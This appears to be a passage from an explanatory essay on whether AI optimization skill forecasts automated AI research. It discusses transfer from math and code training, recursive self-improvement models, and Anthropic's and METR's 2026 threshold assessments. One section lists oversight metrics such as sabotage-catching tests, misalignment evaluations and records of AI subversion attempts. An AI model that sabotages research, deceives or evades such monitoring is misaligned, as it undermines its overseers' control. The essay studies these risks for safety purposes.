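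Such a comparison could penalize good ideas that nobody else has had. But experts who didn't know which proposals came from models gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper. The models' proposals came closest to real papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A single comparison can't show whether judgment is improving, so Anthropic's trend may be real even though the level of judgment is still low.

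### The case against

The strongest reason for doubt is that the tasks agents have mastered aren't a random sample of research. Some participants in a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts thought the tasks AI was taking over were systematically different from the rest, perhaps because they were unusually easy to describe and assess (Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds AI*, 2026). If so, fast progress on those tasks only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

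Suppose research consists of 100 tasks, a program can check 60 of them, and agents master 10 each year, starting with the checkable ones. For the first six years, their record would look the same whether they later mastered all of the other 40 or none of them. Verifier's law predicts the early successes in both cases.

Participants who expected fast progress replied that an apparent obstacle may have a superficial cause. At the time of the workshop in July 2025, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. The other side could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and expect a sudden improvement once somebody fixed them. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute, because each side can explain why a contrary result is temporary.

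Lambert expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential, mainly because of friction. A runaway process would require AI systems to improve themselves without outside help, with each round producing a larger improvement than the last and nothing lost along the way. He expects losses to grow with scale. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, but few people can direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Similar models also tend to produce similar solutions, so each extra agent adds less. Companies can let agents spend up to a million dollars a day on local optimizations, but are unlikely to leave billions of dollars' worth of computing entirely to them.

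He does accept part of the order claim. He expects agents to move from writing kernels to choosing architectures and settings, but sees no simple next step from there to new paradigms. During his PhD, from 2017 to 2022, many people expected automatic searches for architectures and settings to transform the field, but these searches never changed his job.

Some of this friction may be easy to reduce. Agents could assign tasks to other agents, though Lambert thinks they would soon run short of ideas too. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, giving each agent a vague starting direction was enough to keep their ideas varied, and another agent might be able to write such directions. The friction is also weak evidence about whether optimization and research require the same abilities, because a model with excellent research judgment could still have to wait for chips.

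Training may also make optimization a worse predictor of research ability. Developers train models with verifiable rewards on large numbers of math and coding problems. If the skills they learn stay within those fields, the models will keep getting better at optimization without improving in research judgment. But their research should improve too if the training teaches more general habits, such as testing a guess before relying on it.

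### What carries over from math and code

Training on math and training on code seem to help each other. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on one of the two improved even more on the other. Across models trained on math, code or both, scores rose by an average of 11.08 percent on math and 5.82 percent on code, but fell by 0.27 percent on knowledge-heavy tasks. Training on knowledge-heavy reasoning did help with math and code, so the transfer went only one way. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), however, reports that training on math improved puzzle solving but often made coding worse.

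Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well at math hadn't improved on other tasks. They then trained two versions of one 14-billion-parameter model on math, one by reinforcement learning from correct answers and the other by imitating a stronger model's solutions. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of each kind.

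| Version | Math | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 as the reinforcement learning average for other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning clearly did better than imitation at preserving and extending the model's other abilities. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning mainly restores abilities a model lost during earlier imitation training, which suggests a less impressive explanation for some results of this kind. That can't explain the last row of the table, since Huan and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model. But almost everything they tested, including the conversational tasks, has a known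 answer or a fixed rule for scoring.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) included tasks without checkable answers. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. Some copies answered math or general-knowledge questions, and a verifier checked the answers. Another copy answered ordinary chat requests, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the replies. On the two conversation benchmarks, a language model judges whether the reply is better than a reference reply.

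| Training | Math (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Math with a verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many subjects with a verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on math with a verifier also improved chat, giving 45 percent of the gain that chat training gave on AlpacaEval and 71 percent on Arena-Hard. This gain then leveled off, and a model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions scored only 30.3 percent on AlpacaEval. Chat training improved math almost as much as math training did. A second judge gave lower scores to all the models it rated, but the chat-trained model still led by a wide margin.

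If research judgment behaves as conversation did in this experiment, training on kernels would improve it at first but stop helping well before it reached the level direct training could achieve. That comparison is very uncertain, because the models were small and answered single messages, and writing a reply that pleases a judge is a different skill from knowing which experiment to run. None of these studies trained a model on kernels and then tested its research decisions.

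### Training judgment directly

Developers can train research judgment directly, instead of relying on transfer from optimization, if they can put it in a form that can be checked. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) recasts open-ended tasks as multiple-choice questions, so that a verifier can mark the model's choice. Similarly, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains 8-billion-parameter models to predict which of two research ideas will do better before anyone runs the experiment.

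*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) builds such questions from agents' own work. It finds points where a project could have gone two ways, runs both branches to the end, and scores the results. A model gets only the work up to that point and must pick the branch that scored higher. The scores measure the value of a decision whose options look equally good at the time, such as whether to write clean or hasty code when both pass the tests.

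*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses another signal, citations, to train a model to judge research ideas, and reports that the model's judgment holds up on papers from later years and from fields it wasn't trained on. But citations partly measure what is fashionable, so a model could learn to predict the field's preferences, including its mistakes.

Ratings by researchers have a similar weakness, and language models can't easily replace the raters. In *TIGER* (2026), a reward model trained on one PhD researcher's ratings predicted that person's preferences between ideas with 77 percent accuracy. Training on another PhD researcher's ratings gave 75 percent, while training on language models' ratings gave 54 to 67 percent. The comparison included only two researchers, so the result is suggestive at most.

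All these methods need a record of outcomes or opinions, and most have the model choose between ideas that somebody has already proposed. They still weaken the claim that training cannot teach research judgment. If they work, success at optimization also becomes a weaker predictor of success at research. Developers could improve research ability by training it directly, and the timing could have little to do with how well models write kernels.

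### How strong the feedback is

The cause claim depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. They multiply the elasticities of all the links to get the strength of the loop.

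Percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency speeds up as efficiency rises only if a × b is greater than 1, where a is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency and b is the elasticity of the yearly gain in efficiency with respect to capability. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, doubling efficiency raises capability by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and the yearly gain by a factor of 1.74^0.5, or 1.32. But because efficiency has doubled, its percentage growth per year falls to 1.32/2 = 0.66 of what it was.

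| a | b | a × b | Growth rate after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.66 times the old rate |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.0 | Unchanged |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.15 times the old rate |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.62 times the old rate |

The example keeps the number of researchers and chips constant. It also leaves out the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which the full model adds to the product.

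Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, so a given percentage increase in research effort eventually yields the same percentage increase in efficiency. A 1 percent increase in efficiency then adds about 0.065 points to the index. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least about 15 percent for the loop to sustain an acceleration.

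The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's research staff later estimated a fourfold rise in output. Spread over 16 points, that is 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. Research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

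Small changes in the assumptions can strengthen or reverse this conclusion. The staff's estimate is probably too high, and it covers only labor. Applying the earlier labor weight of 0.55 reduces the increase from 9 percent to about 5 percent per point. But the recent increase may have been faster than the average over 16 points. If output doubled over just the last four points, it rose 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which is below even the original 9 percent.

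In a note for METR, two of the paper's coauthors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and better optimization by agents would strengthen that link.

### Acceleration in a narrow range of skills

Even a loop strong enough to sustain itself might not automate all of research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. Models could therefore get rapidly better at whatever raises benchmark scores without getting much better at work that is harder to check, which they suggest might include exercising taste and making major breakthroughs. But narrow progress could also lead to broad capabilities. For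 example, a system trying to raise a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns new tasks from very few examples.

The loop can also weaken as agents use up the improvements they are good at finding. Suppose two parts of training cost the same and agents can improve only one. At first, making that part 1 percent more efficient raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 percent. After a tenfold improvement, that part accounts for only one eleventh of the remaining cost, and another 1 percent adds about 0.09 percent. Hardware also limits how fast kernels can get. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", with the largest gains where checking takes few resources.

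Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar threshold with a different model. He divides g, the amount by which a gain in capability raises later research productivity, by σ, the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify themselves while g/σ is above 1. In his example, σ equals 2/(1 − x), where x measures progress from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods. If g stayed at 3, g/σ would fall from 1.5 today to 1 a third of the way to that limit and 0.75 halfway there.

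In Burtsev's model, adding researchers and chips speeds up progress without changing the ratio. Rapid progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that improvements are amplifying themselves, and rising optimization speedups can't show this either.

### Results that would favor each side

Because both sides can explain away an unwelcome result, a useful test has to state in advance what would count against each view.

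| Test | Result that favors prediction | Result that favors doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model only on optimization, then test its research decisions | They improve nearly as much as with direct training | They barely improve, or soon level off |
| Compare models of similar general ability but different optimization skill | The better optimizer also makes better research decisions | Optimization skill makes no difference |
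| Follow both abilities over several model generations | Research decisions improve after a steady or shrinking delay | The delay grows with each generation |
| Measure research effort per point of capability | It keeps rising after kernels approach hardware limits | It rises briefly and then falls back |
| Record what human researchers still do | Their share of the work shrinks | They keep finding necessary work that agents can't do |

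Comparing models of similar general ability is the most important test of whether optimization and research draw on a shared ability. Without that comparison, a forecaster who saw models improve at both couldn't tell whether the two had anything in common or whether newer models were simply better at everything.

Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly AI systems progress from engineering to running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting strategy. They place performance optimization at the lowest level, engineering. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, though *IdeaTaste* has since begun to measure the quality of ideas. They also warn that evidence about the top levels may not appear until shortly before full automation, which would leave forecasters with good data on optimization but little time to act on evidence about the higher levels.

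## How AI developers use optimization tests as warning signs

Before releasing a model, an AI developer may want to know whether the model could automate AI research. Testing this directly would take months, but an optimization task takes hours. Anthropic has therefore included optimization tasks in its safety evaluations. Its models later became too capable for those tasks, which provides a practical test of whether optimization skill indicates an ability to automate research.

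### Ruling a danger out

A system that can automate AI research should be able to speed up a small training script, so a model that can't do this can't automate research. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a model can automate research, because a model can speed up a script without being able to run a research program.

Suppose an evaluator initially gives a new model a 5 percent chance of being able to automate research, and a model with this ability would pass the test 99 percent of the time. How much a pass should raise the evaluator's estimate then depends on what share of models without the ability also pass.

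| Share of models without the ability that pass | Chance of the ability after a failure | Chance of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06% | 34% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 9.4% |
| 95% | 1.0% | 5.2% |

When nearly every model passes, a pass leaves the estimate almost where it started. A failure would still be reassuring, but few models fail.

A failure is also weaker evidence if the evaluator tested the model badly. A better scaffold can raise scores a lot, as it did in METR's KernelBench study. If a poor scaffold made a capable model fail one time in five, a model that failed in the top row would still have a 1.2 percent chance of being capable, about 20 times the earlier figure.

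### From automated tests to a staff survey

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing the model's abilities and risks. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds at which it plans to take stronger precautions, and one threshold concerns automated AI research and development.

By February 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, its models scored so close to the top on most tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule anything out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In Anthropic's training-code test, the speedup achieved by Claude models rose from 3x to 52x in eleven months.

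To judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It argued that the model couldn't easily automate the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk of it automating research more broadly was therefore very low. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 had already included a staff survey on whether the model could completely replace a junior researcher. The reasoning is the same as for the optimization tasks, but the task is harder and is judged by human opinion instead of a verifier.

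METR (2026) argued that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It criticized the small sample, coarse questions and framing of the report's employee survey, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such effects. Even if all 16 employees surveyed had said no, up to 17 percent of similar employees might have disagreed, at 95 percent confidence. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. Even a well-run test of whether a model can replace a researcher wouldn't detect this speedup.

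The automated tests remained useful only for comparing models. In June, Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 5 below the threshold because it scored lower than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This comparison works only if the stronger model was correctly judged to be below the threshold, and it can't help with a model that is stronger than all the others. In July, Anthropic gave three reasons for placing Claude Opus 5 below the threshold: the model was comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research work, it wasn't close to substituting for research staff, and AI hadn't dramatically accelerated the company's progress.

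### Two years of progress in one

Those two reasons correspond to the two ways of meeting the threshold, which Anthropic updated in August. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the company can also meet it by making two years' worth of normal progress in one year.

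For the second route, Anthropic compares its pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has observed without that help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more. Anthropic also distinguishes doubling the pace from doubling productivity. Researchers would need 3.5 times the output to double the pace, according to the formula with a labor weight of 0.55.

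Automating performance engineering alone would probably not be enough. In the earlier estimates, having agents do all of it, and no other work, would speed up a developer's research by 1.3x or less.

Anthropic measures the pace of AI progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, comparing how steeply scores rise in different periods. If the index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19, the acceleration is 1.9x. As with kernels, a large speedup is easier to get from a slow baseline. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate is 12 points a year, the acceleration is only 1.6x.

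The method is also slow to detect a change. If an index rising 12 points a year began rising twice as fast, a model finished three months later would be only 3 points above the old trend. One unusually good model could be that far above the trend even if the pace hadn't changed.

### The verdicts from August to November 2026

In its August risk report, which covered models up to July 15, Anthropic said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than 2x. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model's AI research abilities as equal to or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1, which had been the company's reference model for such work. Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 "far from substituting" for its research staff, and its internal measures didn't show a sustained 2x acceleration attributable to AI. It said outside testing was consistent with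 this.

METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. It published two reports on November 5, and Anthropic revised its position within days.

| Date in 2026 | Assessment | Estimated acceleration | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, for July | Less than 2x | No |
| September 22 | Anthropic, for Opus 5.5 | No sustained 2x due to AI | No |
| November 5 | METR, for July | 1.97x, from Anthropic's private figures | Plausible, though most of the researchers involved leaned toward no |
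| November 5 | METR, for October | 1.9x on the index | No formal verdict |
| November 9 | Anthropic, for Claude Mythos 5.2 | – | No, but uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic, for the company | No figure | Yes, based on expectations |

Anthropic's August statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with the company that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

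The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, since the 95 percent confidence interval for METR's October figure runs from 1.5x to 2.8x. METR's broader judgment, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3x or 3x wouldn't be surprising. Anthropic had given 1.7x in the card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

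The verdict can also depend on how much of the acceleration counts. If the index grows 90 percent faster than before and AI is responsible for 80 percent of that increase, as METR guesses, AI accounts for 72 of the 90 percentage points, or an acceleration of about 1.7x. AI's contribution alone falls short of a doubling, but the policy requires AI to account for only a substantial part of one.

The index also shares a weakness with the optimization tests it helped to replace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, and so may overstate the real improvement. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, but it is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration.

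Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls, employees using the strongest internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With a labor weight of 0.55, that would speed up research 3.9x, above the top of METR's range. A 1.9x speedup would require only 3.2 times the productivity. METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

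### A threshold met by expectation

Zinner quotes Anthropic's November 10 determination from an amended prospectus for its planned share offering. The company says it has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It doesn't claim that Mythos 5.2 or any other current model has doubled the pace. The policy lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling, which makes sense because benchmark trends show faster research only after that research has produced new models. By November 2, the company had added to its prospectus that it had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterward.

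The verdict on Mythos 5.2 the day before drew criticism. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that, given METR's estimate, Anthropic could not be confident that using the model internally wasn't accelerating its work. But the estimate depended partly on a newer internal model, and METR had tested an early version of Mythos 5.2's family that was better at AI research than the released one. A system card assesses the model that customers will get, but the company's researchers may already be using a stronger one, so an assessment tied to releases can miss some of the acceleration.

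Early warning matters because precautions take time. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development by the time it reaches the threshold. Acting on an expected acceleration gives the company more time to prepare than waiting until it measures a doubling, but outsiders can't easily check the expectation. Zinner points out that the prospectus doesn't identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration.

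### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic also tries to measure automation directly with its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervise the work Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If a newer model gave Claude more credit for the same work than an older one did, the index would rise without any change in who led the work.

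Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated the data and projected that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. If the AI-led share of work starts at 1 percent in February, a straight line reaches 51 percent by February 2027. An S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of AI-led to other work grows by a constant factor, reaches 92 percent by then.

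Both curves assume that the remaining work is the same kind of work Claude already leads. If it is harder to check, the index could level off well below 100 percent.

### Fourteen metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, mostly at the research organization GovAI, proposed a wider set of measures covering how far automation has gone, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work.

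| Metric | What it records |
|---|---|
| AI research evaluations | Scores on engineering, experiments, replication and choosing ideas |
| Comparison trials | Results of people, AI, and people working with AI on the same tasks |
| Oversight tests | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the company's checks catch |
| Misalignment evaluations | Tendency and ability to sabotage, deceive or cheat |
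| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given score |
| Staff surveys | Self-reported use of AI and gains from it |
| High-stakes decisions | Role of AI in launching training runs, dividing up chips and releasing models |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, logged by software |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-produced work, and when people found them |
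| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers |
| Use of computing | Division of chips among research activities |
| Capital share | Computing as a share of research spending |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take with or without human approval |

Optimization tasks are among the evaluations that Chan and colleagues call a leading indicator of whether AI *could* automate research. In their view, rising scores can show that automation is getting closer but may not show how far away it is. They want more tests of work other than software engineering, such as coming up with ideas and choosing among them.

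Some of the other metrics can mislead too. Computing efficiency counts arithmetic operations, so a faster kernel like FlashAttention would not improve it. Headcount might rise shortly before full automation, because human work becomes more valuable while it is still the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics together. The log of researchers' time would also supply the data that Owen called for in 2024, including performance engineering's share of the work.

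The metrics are intended partly for the safety frameworks of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Because some of the data are commercially sensitive, the proposal is for governments to collect them confidentially, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals.

### From saturated tests to the threshold

Anthropic's models had saturated most of the automated tests by February 2026. Seven months later, the company still considered Opus 5.5 far from replacing its researchers, so passing the tests didn't mean replacement was close. Two months after that, however, Anthropic said it had met the threshold by the acceleration route. The company told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions. The tests therefore gave some warning of faster research, even though they were meant to rule out a system that does research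 by itself.

That is one sequence of events at one company. The same models were also getting better at debugging, running experiments and many other tasks, so the timing doesn't show that optimization skill caused the acceleration or was the best predictor of it.

The length of the gap is also partly Anthropic's choice. The company designs the tests, defines the threshold and decides when it has been met, and it changed the definition in August. A stricter definition would have made the gap longer. Anthropic also has conflicting incentives, because meeting the threshold brings costly precautions but rapid progress may appeal to investors.

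METR's access only partly solves this problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. Even METR's researchers, who saw the evidence, were unsure how to interpret much of it. They also examined only Anthropic, so their findings can't show how long such a gap would be at another developer.
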